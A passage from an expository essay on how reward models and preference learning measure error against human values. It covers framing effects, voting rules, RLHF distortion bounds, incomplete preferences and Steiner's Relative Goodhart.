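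A proxy trained on such answers depends on how the developers worded the questions, even if the respondents and the programmes stay the same. If half the questions mention lives saved and half mention deaths, 47 percent of all answers favour the certain programme, so most favour the gamble. If more than 56 percent of the questions mention lives saved, most answers favour the certain programme.

A reward model that isn't given the wording would predict 47 percent for both versions, which adds about 0.13 nats of log loss per answer, more than twice as much as the circle adds. Including the wording in the model's input removes this added loss, because the model can then predict both 72 and 22 percent. But to do so it must score the same programme differently under different descriptions, so its scores don't rank the programmes themselves.

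Which option people prefer can also depend on how they are asked to respond. In *Reversals of Preference between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), Lichtenstein and Slovic compared bets offering a high chance of a modest prize with bets offering a lower chance of a larger one. Many people chose the safer bet but put a higher price on the riskier one. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same pattern among gamblers in a Las Vegas casino.

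Suppose someone prices the safer bet at $3 and the riskier one at $5, but picks the safer bet when offered both. A proxy trained on her prices will select the riskier bet, and one trained on her choices will select the safer bet. Each could score perfectly on new data of the kind it was trained on.

Her answers even form a circle if her price for a bet is the amount of cash she values equally. Her prices then imply that she prefers $4 to the safer bet and the riskier bet to $4, yet she prefers the safer bet to the riskier one. Someone who thinks that pricing and choosing bring out different preferences can deny that there is a circle, but then has to say which of the two belongs in the target.

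### Treating the variation as noise

The usual response in machine learning is to assume that each person has one utility function and sometimes slips. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe the most common version, called Boltzmann rationality. The probability of choosing an option c is proportional to

e^(β × expected utility of c)

where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. At β = 0 the choices are random, and as β grows they come closer to always picking the best one. The Bradley-Terry formula is the special case of two options, with β absorbed into the scores.

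This model cannot produce the disease results. The two versions describe the same outcomes, so their expected utilities are the same. If the certain programme has the higher expected utility, most people should choose it under either wording. Letting β vary with the wording doesn't help, because β affects how large the majority is but not which programme gets it.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) gives conditions under which variation is harmless. It defines "hidden context" as anything that influences an answer without being an input to the reward model, such as the wording or the identity of the rater. If hidden context raises or lowers each option's utility independently, with the same distribution for every option, and that distribution is not too unusual, the learned scores will rank the options by their average utility. Random slips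 of attention could fit this description, but framing does not, because one change of wording affects both programmes at once and makes one more attractive relative to the other.

They also propose a way to detect the problem. Their model estimates a distribution of scores for each answer instead of a single score, and a statistic called r² measures the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. They tested it on chatbot data in which some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. In one version of the model, r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined. A developer can use a low r² to detect that something unrecorded is affecting the raters' judgments, but not to decide which judgments to use as the target.

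### Correcting the variation as a mistake

Another response is to model people's biases and correct for them. If people are too cautious when they read about lives saved, a system could adjust for this to recover what they really prefer. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a list of known biases may omit important ones. Some researchers have therefore tried to learn biases and preferences together from people's behaviour.

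The same behaviour fits very different combinations of preferences and skill at choosing. A person who chooses the certain programme may prefer it and choose well, or she may prefer the gamble and choose as badly as possible. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a result by Armstrong and Mindermann that favouring simpler explanations does not rule out the second possibility, so a developer has to add assumptions about what counts as a mistake.

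Economists have a parallel debate. Some explain inconsistent choices as the product of errors and try to reconstruct the preferences a person would have without them. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden call this "preference purification" in *Preference Purification and the Inner Rational Agent* (2016). They argue that it treats a human being as a rational agent trapped inside a faulty psychological shell, and that psychology gives us no reason to believe this inner agent exists.

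They discuss a cafeteria customer who picks whichever dessert is at the front of the display, cake on some days and fruit on others. Even with all the relevant information, unlimited attention, complete self-control and perfect reasoning, he might still feel more like having cake when he saw it first. His preference would then depend on the display, with no false belief or error of logic to correct.

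The objection is strongest where no fact is in dispute. Someone who rejects the certain programme because she misread 400 deaths as 4,000 has made a mistake, and we know which of her answers to discard. But "200 people will be saved" and "400 people will die" are both true descriptions of that programme. A purifier may be right that a sensible person would make the same choice under either description, but that alone doesn't determine which programme she should choose. Whether a proxy is in error when it selects the certain programme therefore depends on which programme the corrected preference favours.

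### Keeping only what choices agree on

Bernheim and Rangel (2009), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, do not look for a true preference. They use "ancillary conditions" to mean features of a choice that should not matter to its evaluation, such as the wording or order of the options. They rank option x above option y if the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions.

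The resulting relation cannot be circular as long as people choose something from every menu. Suppose it ranked A above B, B above C, and C above A. A person offered all three could not choose B because A is available, C because B is available, or A because C is available, so she would have to choose nothing.

In the disease problem, a person whose choice changes with the wording has no ranking between the two programmes, so the regret from a system's selecting either one has no single value for her. If a third programme would certainly leave all 600 people dead, and she never chooses it under any wording when another is available, it ranks below both of the others. A system that selects it has made an error however the developers worded the question.

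However, each additional condition can only remove rankings. One careless click on the deadly programme would stop it from ranking below the others. Applied strictly to the two-thirds circle, the rule ranks nothing, because the person sometimes chooses each answer over each of the others. Bernheim and Rangel therefore let an analyst discard choices when there is independent evidence that the person misunderstood the options. This requires a narrower judgement about mistakes than purification does, because the analyst has to know only that the person got the facts wrong, not what she would otherwise have wanted.

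### Conflict between people

Suppose everyone has a stable ranking, but the rankings differ. Three people rank the options A, B, C, and two people rank them B, C, A. By majority vote, A beats both B and C by three to two. Under the Borda count, which gives each option one point for every option ranked below it, B wins with 7 points, while A gets 6 and C gets 2.

A proxy that selects A is therefore correct under majority rule and wrong under the Borda count. We could also add up how much each option is worth to each person, but we can't work out those values from the rankings alone. Here are two sets of utilities that fit the same five rankings.

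| | Utilities of the three (A, B, C) | Utilities of the two (A, B, C) | Average for A | Average for B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 1, 0.9, 0 | 0, 1, 0.5 | 0.60 | 0.94 |
| Case 2 | 1, 0.1, 0 | 0.8, 1, 0.9 | 0.92 | 0.46 |

If the target is average utility, selecting A has a regret of 0.34 in the first case and none in the second. The five people give the same complete and consistent rankings in both cases, so a developer who had only the rankings could not tell the cases apart.

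Ordinary preference learning combines conflicting preferences by a particular rule, even if the developers never chose one. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a Bradley-Terry reward model ranks options by their Borda count if developers draw pairs uniformly at random and collect enough data. This is because, when the model fits the data as well as it can, each option's predicted number of wins equals its actual number. An option with a higher score therefore has more actual wins as well as more predicted ones, and its average share of wins is its Borda count on a different scale.

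For our five people, the best-fitting scores are about 0.31 for B, 0 for A and −1.24 for C. The model predicts that 58 percent of people prefer B to A, but 60 percent prefer A to B. In voting theory, a rule is Condorcet-consistent if it selects an option that beats every other by majority whenever one exists. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists violations of Condorcet consistency among the defects that reward models inherit from the Borda count.

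The result also depends on options that nobody should choose. All five people rank C below B, so C is never the best choice. But if the developers leave C out of the comparisons, A beats B and becomes the winner. Developers decide which answers to show raters, so they can change the winner without changing anyone's preferences.

Raters can also change the winner by misreporting their rankings. If the three people who favour A pretend to rank B last, the Borda scores become 6 for A, 5 for C and 4 for B, and A wins. The proxy then fits the reported rankings perfectly but differs from the result the rule would give for the real ones. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) studies rules that give people no reason to misreport, mainly random dictatorship, in which the system picks one person at random and follows her ranking. A then wins with a probability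 of three fifths. No single answer is right under this rule, and a system that always selected A would depart from it 40 percent of the time.

### What comparisons leave out

Siththaranjan and colleagues illustrate the missing information with a chatbot that advises students on university admissions. Most of its users come from wealthier families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Reading about the grant is a small nuisance to them but extremely useful to the minority who need it. A reward model trained on everyone's comparisons learns to give higher scores to answers that leave the grant out, although including it would produce higher average utility.

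The reward model can rank options in a different order from their average utilities even when no majority outvotes a minority with more at stake. In the second case in the table, average utility is 0.92 for A, 0.46 for B and 0.36 for C, and a majority agrees with this order on every pair, but the reward model puts B first. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that such cases exist, and also that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, however many it collects.

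Their proof assumes that a person with a given hidden context always picks the option she values more, so her choices don't show how strongly she prefers it. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) makes the more favourable assumption that each person has a fixed utility between 0 and 1 for every answer and chooses between two answers by the Bradley-Terry formula, with the same β for everyone. Choices then carry some information about the strength of preferences. At β = 5, for example, someone picks an answer she values more by 0.1 about 62 percent of the time, and one she values more by 1 about 99 percent of the time.

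They define the distortion of a training method as the worst-case value of

highest achievable average utility / average utility that the method achieves

A distortion of 1 is perfect, and a distortion of 2 means that people could get only half of what was possible. When each person supplies a single comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

This is about 1.08 at β = 1 and 2.53 at β = 5.

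An example shows where the limit comes from. Suppose that about 2.5 percent of people value one special answer at 1 and all the others at 0, while everyone else values the special answer at 0 and each of the others at 0.01. At β = 5, the first group chooses the special answer almost every time and the second group chooses it slightly less than half the time, so comparisons between any two answers split evenly overall. The special answer's average value is about 2.5 times that of any other, but the data would look the same whichever answer was special. If there are many answers, a method has almost no chance of identifying it.

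Gölz and colleagues prove that Nash learning achieves the best possible guarantee. Reinforcement learning from human feedback does worse. If the trained system may choose any answer, its distortion is at most the square of the limit, or about 6.4 at β = 5. For large β, the distortion is at least roughly β, twice the optimum. In practice, developers also keep the trained chatbot close to the model they started from, and then the distortion can grow exponentially with β. In the example Gölz and colleagues give, nearly all the comparisons involve an answer that the starting model hardly ever gives. The reward model fits those comparisons well but misjudges the two answers the chatbot can choose between.

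In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited*, Oko, Ulichney and colleagues trace the exponential growth to this mismatch. They study a version of the method that limits how extreme the rewards can be. When the compared answers come from the same distribution as the starting model's output, the distortion grows only in proportion to β, which is the best possible up to a constant factor. They find that a mismatch makes some loss unavoidable, but it is moderate unless the mismatch is extreme. Disagreement between people is therefore less damaging to the standard method than the 2025 result suggested, as long as developers collect comparisons on answers their chatbot is likely to give.

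All these results assume that average utility is a definite quantity. The model gives each person one utility function, which excludes circular preferences and framing effects within a person. It also assumes that different people's utilities share a common scale. Because β is the same for everyone, if one person picks A over B 90 percent of the time and another picks B over A 60 percent of the time, the model treats the first as having the stronger preference, though that person may simply be more decisive. Distortion thus measures how much people can lose because a definite target is hard to discover.

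### Giving different people different answers

A chatbot can avoid some of these conflicts by giving different people different answers. If it gives A to the three people who rank A first and B to the other two, all five get their first choice. Brodkey and colleagues develop a training method, GLHF (Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback), for use when each user's groups are known. With enough data, every group gets the guarantee that Nash learning provides for the whole population, even when the groups overlap. If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer, and the system is allowed to give it every time, the group's distortion approaches 1.

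They tested the method on people's ratings of four coffees, using one simulated comparison per person for training and the remaining ratings to measure the outcome. The average distortion for the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The target in this test is an average of recorded ratings, calculated as if a given rating meant the same to everyone.

Personalisation also changes the benchmark for measuring error. Suppose half the users value only the first of two answers and half value only the second. The best single answer has an average utility of 0.5, but a system that knows which answer each user values can achieve 1. Measured against the best single answer, the personalised system's distortion is 0.5/1, or one half. A distortion below 1 would be impossible if that answer were the best available outcome.

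Personalisation doesn't help when everyone has to live with the same result, as with a public budget or the railway junction. Somebody then has to choose a rule for combining preferences. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, argues that conflicting values do not define a unique target and that combining them can just move the ethical choice elsewhere. He considers a reply by Gabriel and Keeling, who propose aligning AI with principles produced by a fair process. Großmann finds this more plausible than assuming a single correct set of values, but objects that people would have to agree on what makes a process fair.

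Moving the choice from the options to the rule still helps in calculating error. If the five people agree to use the Borda count, selecting A is an error of one point, and they can check the arithmetic, whereas under majority rule selecting A is correct. But the three who favour A have a reason to prefer majority rule, so the dispute about the options may become a dispute about the rule.

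## Measuring error against a set of acceptable utility functions

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked without contradicting one another. Someone may not rank two options against each other and still rank both above a third. A set of utility functions can represent both facts.

### The small-improvement argument

The philosopher Joseph Raz described someone choosing between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist, where neither seems better. If the two careers were equally good, a small raise in the lawyer's salary would make the legal career better. Raz thought it would not. If he is right, the two careers were not equally good.

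According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values*, the philosopher Ruth Chang named this the small-improvement argument. In its general form, A is neither better nor worse than B, and a slightly improved version of A, called A+, is not better than B either, so A and B are not equally good.

No single utility function fits these judgements. If neither A nor B is better, then V(A) must equal V(B). Since V(A+) is greater than V(A), it must also be greater than V(B), which contradicts the judgement that A+ is not better than B.

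A developer could use the same test on people who rate a chatbot's answers. Suppose a rater cannot choose between two answers. If she finds them equally good, a system that selects either one has zero regret, but if she has no ranking, the regret is undefined. To test which is true, the developer could correct a spelling mistake in one answer and ask her again. She would now pick the corrected answer if she had found them equally good, but might still be unable to choose if she had no ranking.

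### Parity and vagueness

Philosophers disagree about what the argument shows. *The Possibility of Parity* (Chang 2002) describes three common reactions to hard comparisons. Some philosophers think that one option is better or the two are equal, but we don't know which. Raz and others think the options are incomparable, so even someone who knew everything about them could not rank them. Others think "better" is vague and these options are a borderline case.

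Chang rejects the assumption, shared by all of these philosophers, that if two options are comparable, one must be better or they must be equal. She argues that Mozart and Michelangelo are comparable in creativity, even though neither is more creative and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative. She describes them as "on a par".

To show that Michelangelo and Mozart are comparable, Chang imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, running from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. This last sculptor is comparable with Mozart. Chang holds that a small difference in a single respect cannot make a comparable pair incomparable, so each sculptor further up the series is also comparable with Mozart, including Michelangelo.

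This resembles the puzzle in which removing one grain from a heap never stops it from being a heap. Chang recognizes the resemblance and argues separately that parity is not a kind of vagueness, but grants in later work that the small-improvement argument by itself is consistent with vagueness.

John Broome defends the vagueness reading in his chapter of Andersson and Herlitz's *Value Incommensurability* (2022). His example is Jean-Paul Sartre's student, who must choose between staying in occupied France with his mother and leaving to join the Free French forces in Britain. Leaving is definitely better if the journey is easy and he is likely to contribute a great deal, and staying is definitely better if the journey is so dangerous that he will probably fail. In some cases between these extremes, neither choice is definitely better.

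Broome analyses a vague word as a collection of precise ones, which he calls its sharpenings. For example, one sharpening of "bald" might be "having fewer than 5,000 hairs", and another might set the limit at 10,000. A statement is definitely true if it is true on every sharpening. In the middle cases, "leaving is better than staying" is true on some sharpenings of "better" but not on others.

Broome once argued for this view from what he called the collapsing principle. Suppose staying is definitely not better than leaving, but it is unclear whether leaving is better than staying. Leaving then seems to have the advantage, so according to the principle it is definitely better. If the principle always held, two options could never be definitely unranked.

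Luke Elson found a counterexample. When he plans a holiday, he prefers any large country to any country that is not large, and otherwise doesn't care about size. China is definitely large, Ireland is definitely not, and France is on the borderline. Ireland is definitely not better than France, but France may be better than Ireland, so by the principle France is definitely better, which could be true only if France were definitely large. The same reasoning about France and China implies that France is definitely not large. Broome now accepts that the principle is sometimes false, though he thinks it may hold in ordinary cases.

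His other argument is that comparisons change gradually. As the journey to Britain gets safer, leaving should come steadily closer to being better than staying. This happens on the vagueness reading, because leaving is better on more and more of the sharpenings. If the two options were definitely unranked throughout the middle cases, it is hard to see how a safer journey could bring leaving closer to being better. Broome regards this as evidence for his view but not proof.

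The dispute affects what we can say about a system that chooses for the student. Suppose it sends him to Britain in one of the middle cases, and each sharpening ranks one choice above the other. On Broome's reading, either going or staying is then definitely a mistake, but it is indeterminate which. On Raz's reading, neither is a mistake. Philosophers on every side can call it an error if the system instead sends the student to a prison camp, where he can help neither his mother nor his country.

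A model of incomplete preferences should be able to represent this kind of agreement. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues mention interval-valued utilities, which give each option a range of values instead of a single number. Suppose the legal career is worth 40 to 60 and the musical career 45 to 65. If one option is better only when its whole range lies above the other's, neither career is better. But a small raise might shift the legal career's range to 41 to 61. That overlaps with its old range, so the model would not rank the better-paid job above the same job with less pay. Chang's *Parity, interval value, and choice* argues on different grounds that intervals cannot represent parity.

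A set of utility functions avoids the problem with the raise, because every function in the set can rank the better-paid job above the other one while the functions disagree about music and law. It also fits several of the philosophical readings. Broome could treat each function as a sharpening of "better". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Wlodek Rabinowicz holds that X is better than Y if reason requires us to prefer X, and that they are on a par if reason permits either preference. He could treat each function as a reasonable set of preferences.

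### Experiments on incomplete preferences

Most choice experiments cannot detect incomplete preferences because participants have to choose something. An experimenter could let participants decline and then pick an option for them at random, but some may decline because they like leaving the decision to chance.

Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) avoided this problem in *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*. They asked more than 1,300 people to compare gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb on a given date. One gamble paid $2 if it was a verb and $14 if it was not. Participants could skip any comparison. Nielsen and Rigotti estimated each participant's preferences from the comparisons she answered, predicted her choice in a question she had not seen, and paid her according to that prediction. Participants therefore had a reason to answer when they knew their preferences, but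 not to guess when they didn't.

In the main sample, 39 percent of people declined to rank at least one pair of gambles, but they did so in only about 3 percent of all comparisons. Declining was distinct from reporting a tie, because people could also say they liked both gambles equally. When Nielsen and Rigotti made the gambles more complex and ambiguous, the share who declined at least once rose to 76 percent.

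The same people also compared the gambles without the option of skipping or reporting a tie. Without those options, their choices violated transitivity far more often, and missing preferences and ties could account for about a third of the violations. Ninety-five percent of participants stated a clear preference at least once when they could skip and chose the opposite when they had to choose. These reversals were most common in the comparisons that other participants tended to skip. Nielsen and Rigotti take this as evidence that many people have gaps in their preferences that they don't report or don't know about. Some of the reversals could be ordinary mistakes, so 95 percent is not an estimate of how many people have incomplete preferences.

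Someone may be unable to rank two gambles because she is unsure how likely each result is, or because she is unsure how much risk she is willing to take. Only the second reason calls for more than one utility function. Among people who said they were certain of the odds, 36 percent left a pair unranked, compared with 43 percent of those who were uncertain. Telling people the exact probabilities did not change the percentage who left a pair unranked. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people leave pairs unranked mainly because of their tastes.

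*Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (Cettolin and Riedl, 2019) looked for gaps in people's preferences that come from unknown probabilities. About half of the participants made choices that do not fit complete preferences satisfying certainty independence, a standard condition under which mixing two gambles with the same sure payment leaves their ranking unchanged. A further experiment tested whether these people had incomplete preferences or complete preferences that violate the condition. About half of them behaved as if their preferences were incomplete, about a third behaved as if they liked to randomise, and the rest fitted both explanations.

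When an experiment requires a choice every time, missing preferences can show up only as inconsistent choices. In *Ever since Ellsberg*, Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) analysed the choices of 154 people who repeatedly divided a budget among three assets at changing prices. Only 20 made choices that fitted some utility function perfectly. The others may have had incomplete preferences, or they may have had complete ones and made small mistakes.

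The evidence therefore suggests that many people's preferences have gaps, though people report few of them when the options are simple. Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that forced choices are a fairly good guide in such cases. They expect more gaps when the options are more complicated. Two careers, for example, are much harder to compare than two sums of money that depend on the same event.

### From a ranking with gaps to a set of functions

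Dubra, Maccheroni and Ok (2004), in *Expected utility theory without the completeness axiom*, proved that a set of utility functions can represent a ranking that leaves some pairs of options unranked. The theorem assumes the other standard axioms of expected utility: preferences are transitive, mixing two gambles with the same third gamble in the same proportion does not change how they rank, and preferences do not jump suddenly as probabilities change. It covers any finite list of outcomes and many infinite ones.

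If someone's preferences satisfy these axioms, there is a set 𝒰 of utility functions such that, for any gambles p and q,

p is at least as good as q if and only if E_p[u] ≥ E_q[u] for every u in 𝒰

where E_p[u] is the expected value of the function u under the gamble p. Every function in the set has to agree before we can rank the two gambles. If one function favours p and another favours q, the person has no ranking between them. If the set contains only one function, her preferences are complete and we are back to ordinary expected utility.

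The theorem does not apply to circular preferences, because it assumes transitivity. It also does not apply to someone whose preferences reverse when the wording changes, unless we first keep only the rankings that hold under every wording, as Bernheim and Rangel do.

Different sets of utility functions can represent the same preferences. Multiplying one function by ten changes only its unit, so the functions agree in exactly the same cases as before. We can also add a weighted average of two functions to the set, because when both rank p at least as high as q, so does their average. Dubra and colleagues show that the set is unique "in a well defined sense", but that sense has to allow for changes like these. We therefore can't tell from a person's preferences how large a unit on one function is compared with a unit on another.

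### Four plans and two targets

Suppose the woman who wants both a quiet life and an interesting one must choose among the four plans. Plan A is the quietest, C is the most interesting, B is a compromise, and D is neither quiet nor interesting. Two utility functions are acceptable readings of her values, and nothing about her favours either. The quiet reading gives the original target values, while the lively reading reverses the order of A, B and C.

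| Plan | Proxy score | Value, quiet reading | Value, lively reading | Regret, quiet reading | Regret, lively reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 100 | 20 | 0 | 80 |
| B | 7 | 70 | 70 | 30 | 30 |
| C | 9 | 40 | 100 | 60 | 0 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 100 |

The system still picks C, which is an error of 60 on the quiet reading and no error on the lively one. Reporting the average, 30, would be misleading because neither reading gives that figure and there is no hidden fact for it to estimate.

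Choosing D would be a determinate error, meaning an error under every admissible utility function. A, B and C rank above D on both readings, so we can call this choice a mistake without deciding how much she values quiet.

Whether choosing B is an error depends on which utility functions we list. With only the two readings listed, B seems to be a determinate error too, because its regret is 30 under both. But no other plan is better than B on both readings, since A is worse on the lively one and C is worse on the quiet one. Suppose we also admit a weighted average, with 60 percent on the quiet reading and 40 percent on the lively one. Plans A through D are then worth 68, 70, 64 and 0, so B is the best plan. Adding this average doesn't change how she ranks any plans or gambles. D remains an error however we mix the two readings.

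A cautious system might choose the plan with the smallest worst-case regret. The largest regrets are 80 for A, 30 for B, 60 for C and 100 for D, so it would choose B. Multiplying the lively reading by ten gives the plans values of 200, 700, 1,000 and 0 on that reading, and regrets of 800, 300, 0 and 1,000. The worst-case regret is now 300 for B and still 60 for C, so the system would choose C. Changing the unit therefore changes the recommendation, although A is still better than D.

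One remedy is to measure each regret as a fraction of the distance between the worst and the best plan on the same reading. Multiplying a function by ten then has no effect, and B is again the cautious choice. But the result depends on which plans are on the list. Suppose we add a plan E, worth 0 on the quiet reading and −900 on the lively one, in the original units. The range on the lively reading grows from 100 to 1,000, so A's regret on that reading falls from 80 percent to 8 percent. Adding E therefore makes A the cautious choice, even though nobody would choose E.

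| Claim | What the claim requires |
|---|---|
| A is better than D | The ranking on each reading |
| C is the best plan on one reading but not on the other | The ranking on each reading |
| On the quiet reading, C falls short by 60 percent of the range | Differences between values on the quiet reading |
| B has the smallest worst-case regret | A common unit for both readings |
| B has a higher average value than A | A common unit and a weight for each reading |
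| B has the highest worst-case value | A common unit and a common zero |

The last claim needs a common zero because it compares the values themselves. Adding 100 to every value on the lively reading raises A's worst-case value from 20 to 100 and leaves B's at 70, so A then ranks first.

The same difficulties arise when we add up the interests of several people, though here both functions describe one person. A developer can choose a common scale and calculate worst-case regret to several decimal places, but that scale is not part of the person's preferences. Minimising worst-case regret on it also fills gaps in those preferences, because it can rank B above C when the person has no preference between them.

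### Relative Goodhart

Charlie Steiner's account of values could explain why there might be several acceptable utility functions. He treats people as physical systems and values as part of the simplified models we use to understand them. Two observers might agree about everything a reluctant addict does and says, yet one might describe him as wanting heroin and the other as not wanting it. Steiner compares a value to the ideal gas law, which is useful under many conditions though it is not a fundamental law of physics.

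Steiner's Relative Goodhart applies Goodhart's law to these models. A system that optimises hard for one of them tends to reach outcomes that score badly under other reasonable models.

He discusses trainers who gave dolphins a fish for each piece of rubbish they brought in. The dolphins learned to tear the rubbish into smaller pieces. Any reasonable model of the trainers includes a desire for a clean pool, so the result is bad under every such model, as plan D is. *Goodhart: Endgame* acknowledges that in easy cases like this one, Relative Goodhart looks the same as the usual version. The two differ in cases like plan C, where reasonable models disagree.

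Steiner expects disagreement mainly in unfamiliar situations. We can picture a whole game of noughts and crosses and decide how we want it to end, but we cannot do this for a galaxy. We can only apply preferences we developed for smaller things, and these may conflict. A preference's "domain of validity" is his term for the range of situations in which similar models of that preference roughly agree, and he wants AI systems to keep the world inside that range.

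He illustrates the temptation to leave with a system that has ten models of someone's tastes in food. Nine of them rate a certain meal at 2 out of 10. The tenth rates it at 1,000 out of 10. Should the system serve it? The average rating is

(9 × 2 + 1,000) / 10 = 101.8

The median is 2. Suppose there is also an ordinary meal that all ten models rate at 8. A system that maximises the average serves the strange meal, while one that maximises the median serves the ordinary meal.

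Steiner favours caution because he does not want a system to pursue a result that would thrill him according to one model of him but makes little sense according to the others. He suggests giving more weight to the pessimistic models, or even penalising a plan when the models' ratings of it differ. The ten ratings of the strange meal have a standard deviation of 299.4, so subtracting a third of that from their average brings the meal's score back down to 2.

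The recommendation changes if the person has one true V and the models are ten equally likely guesses about it. There is then a one in ten chance that the strange meal is worth 1,000 to her, and she should choose it because its expected value of 101.8 is far better than a certain 8. Steiner accepts that averaging would be right under these conditions, but he denies that the models are guesses about a single fact. If he is right, the one in ten figure is not a probability, because no later discovery could show that the tenth model was correct.

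Someone who believes in a true V can also refuse the strange meal. A rating of 1,000 out of 10 looks like a fault in the model, and Goodhart's law is a reason to suspect such a high estimate, so she could give the tenth model much less than a one in ten chance of being right. She would refuse the meal if she put that chance below about 0.6 percent. The meal case therefore doesn't show that cautious people must give up on true values. But her caution has a limit, because if the tenth model rated the meal at a million, she would refuse only if she put the chance below about six in a million, while the median rating would still be 2.

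Both calculations also assume that the ten models share a scale. If the tenth model uses smaller units, its 1,000 might mean the same as another model's 10. Steiner acknowledges that nobody yet knows how to compare preferences across different models of the world. Without a common scale, we can still count how many models rank each meal higher, and nine of the ten favor the ordinary meal. But serving the strange meal is then not a determinate error, because one model ranks it higher. Steiner's caution therefore goes beyond what all ten rankings support and needs a further justification.

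Caution also has drawbacks. One commenter on *Goodhart: Endgame* points out that sometimes every option is unfamiliar, particularly if people want AI systems to invent new technologies. An instruction to stay where the models agree gives no guidance if they disagree about every available option. The essay concedes that avoiding unfamiliar situations can be a serious limitation for anyone who plans to transform the galaxy. Steiner accepts this limitation because he thinks there is no wonderful world hidden among the states where the models disagree. In his view, the concept of human preferences breaks down there. This is a substantial claim, and the disagreement between models doesn't establish it. When Armstrong's V′ exceeds the proxy in an extreme outcome, that outcome really is wonderful according to V′.

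### Who decides which functions are admissible

Adding a function to the set can remove determinate errors but cannot create them. For example, if we add the negative of the quiet reading, D is the best plan under that new function, so choosing D is no longer an error under every function in the set. A person's behaviour alone does not exclude the new function, so anyone who calls choosing D an error needs other grounds for excluding it.

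Steiner proposes judging a model of someone's preferences by how useful it is for its size. He calls a preference "competent" if treating a person as having it helps predict what they do across many situations. Suppose someone reliably takes two bananas over one. The simple model that they prefer two bananas then predicts many of their choices. The model would be much less useful if their answer changed with the phrasing of the question or the order in which they heard the arguments. One version of the test counts the bits a model saves in prediction and subtracts the bits needed to describe it.

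Steiner restricts the test to models that describe a person as an agent with goals, because a detailed physical simulation might predict her movements without mentioning preferences at all. He admits he has no full definition of this class. He also warns that usefulness is not the same as importance, since someone may have consistent preferences about bananas and confused ones about the things she cares about most.

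Steiner therefore also appeals to people's preferences about how others should model them, which he calls meta-preferences. Someone may want an observer to treat one of their habits as an addiction rather than as something they want. Someone who enjoys both sugar and dancing may want an observer to see that they should not stay at home eating sugar forever. *Goodhart: Endgame* holds that people may want an AI system to reason about them in a particular way without a deep justification for it.

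This is circular, because a system must already have a model of a person to learn how he wants to be modelled. Suppose the reluctant addict says that he wants people to treat his craving as an illness. An observer who models him as not wanting heroin takes this as a sincere preference. An observer who models him as wanting heroin may think he is trying to please his doctor. Each observer can interpret his words to fit the model she started with.

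Steiner acknowledges the self-reference and thinks it is acceptable. The test still has some content, because a model can fail by its own standard. If the observer who thinks the addict wants heroin also accepts that he is sincere about the illness, then her model of him includes his preference not to be modelled as wanting heroin, which gives her a reason to revise it. But several models may pass this test, in which case the outcome depends on which one the system starts with. Steiner accepts this too, and says some such dependence is unavoidable because a system must start with some idea of whose values it is supposed to learn.

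### Whether all the models can be wrong

If a person has a true V, ten models can agree with one another and still be wrong about it, because their agreement may show only that they learned from the same data and share the same gap. Suppose all ten learned a woman's tastes from her restaurant reviews and give a peanut dish a 9. If she has since developed a peanut allergy that the reviews don't mention, all ten scores are wrong for the same reason.

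Steiner cannot describe this as a failure to match her true values, but he can still say that the ten models are wrong compared with one that should have been in the set. A model that included her medical records would predict her better, and it would rate the dish at 0. A system that contained only the ten models would have no sign of the problem. Too broad a set of models removes real determinate errors, and too narrow a set produces false ones. Here, serving her a plain salad, which all ten models rated at 6, would count as a determinate error.

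On Steiner's view, no error could remain once we had considered every reasonable model. If all of them rated an outcome as excellent, he would have nothing left to compare them with. Someone who believes in a true V can say that the outcome might still be bad. Whether this is an advantage of her view depends on whether we can make sense of a value that no reasonable way of understanding the person would reveal.

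### Whether difficulty shows that true values do not exist

A commenter on the first essay in Steiner's series argues that the choices Steiner lists, such as what counts as the person, show that the right values would be hard to find, not that they don't exist. Steiner answers that he was mainly criticizing the simple picture in which people have a utility function and we judge an AI system by it. He wants to know how to describe misalignment without assuming a unique standard of this kind.

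The commenter is right about the logic, since a quantity like Caesar's weight can be definite even if nobody can learn it. To conclude that there is no true V, Steiner needs the further claim that even the complete facts about a person would leave more than one model acceptable. *Goodhart: Endgame* treats this claim as a condition, saying that if knowing the exact state of someone's brain still leaves room for different conclusions about what he wants, then his feeling that he has one set of true values is no foundation for an AI system. An opponent can accept that whole statement and deny that the condition holds, perhaps because she thinks there is one correct way to interpret brains that nobody has found yet.

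The small-improvement argument gives Steiner some independent support because it suggests that people's preferences have gaps even about familiar choices such as careers. It isn't conclusive, since some philosophers think that one career is better and we don't know which.

The commenter also argues that Goodhart's law is a warning even if there are no true values. An argument that a task is difficult is stronger if it grants favourable assumptions, and a definite target is one. If optimising a proxy is dangerous even when V exists, removing V doesn't make it safe, and may make the problem harder or at least different.

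Determinate errors are useful whether or not there is a true V. If there is one and it belongs to the admissible set, an error under every function in the set is also an error under V. Someone who believes in true values and someone who follows Steiner can therefore agree that the system should not choose D, provided they agree on the set. They still disagree about C. The believer thinks its regret is either 60 or 0 and that better evidence could reveal which, while Steiner thinks someone could know everything about the woman and still be left with both numbers.

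## When the system changes the values it is judged by

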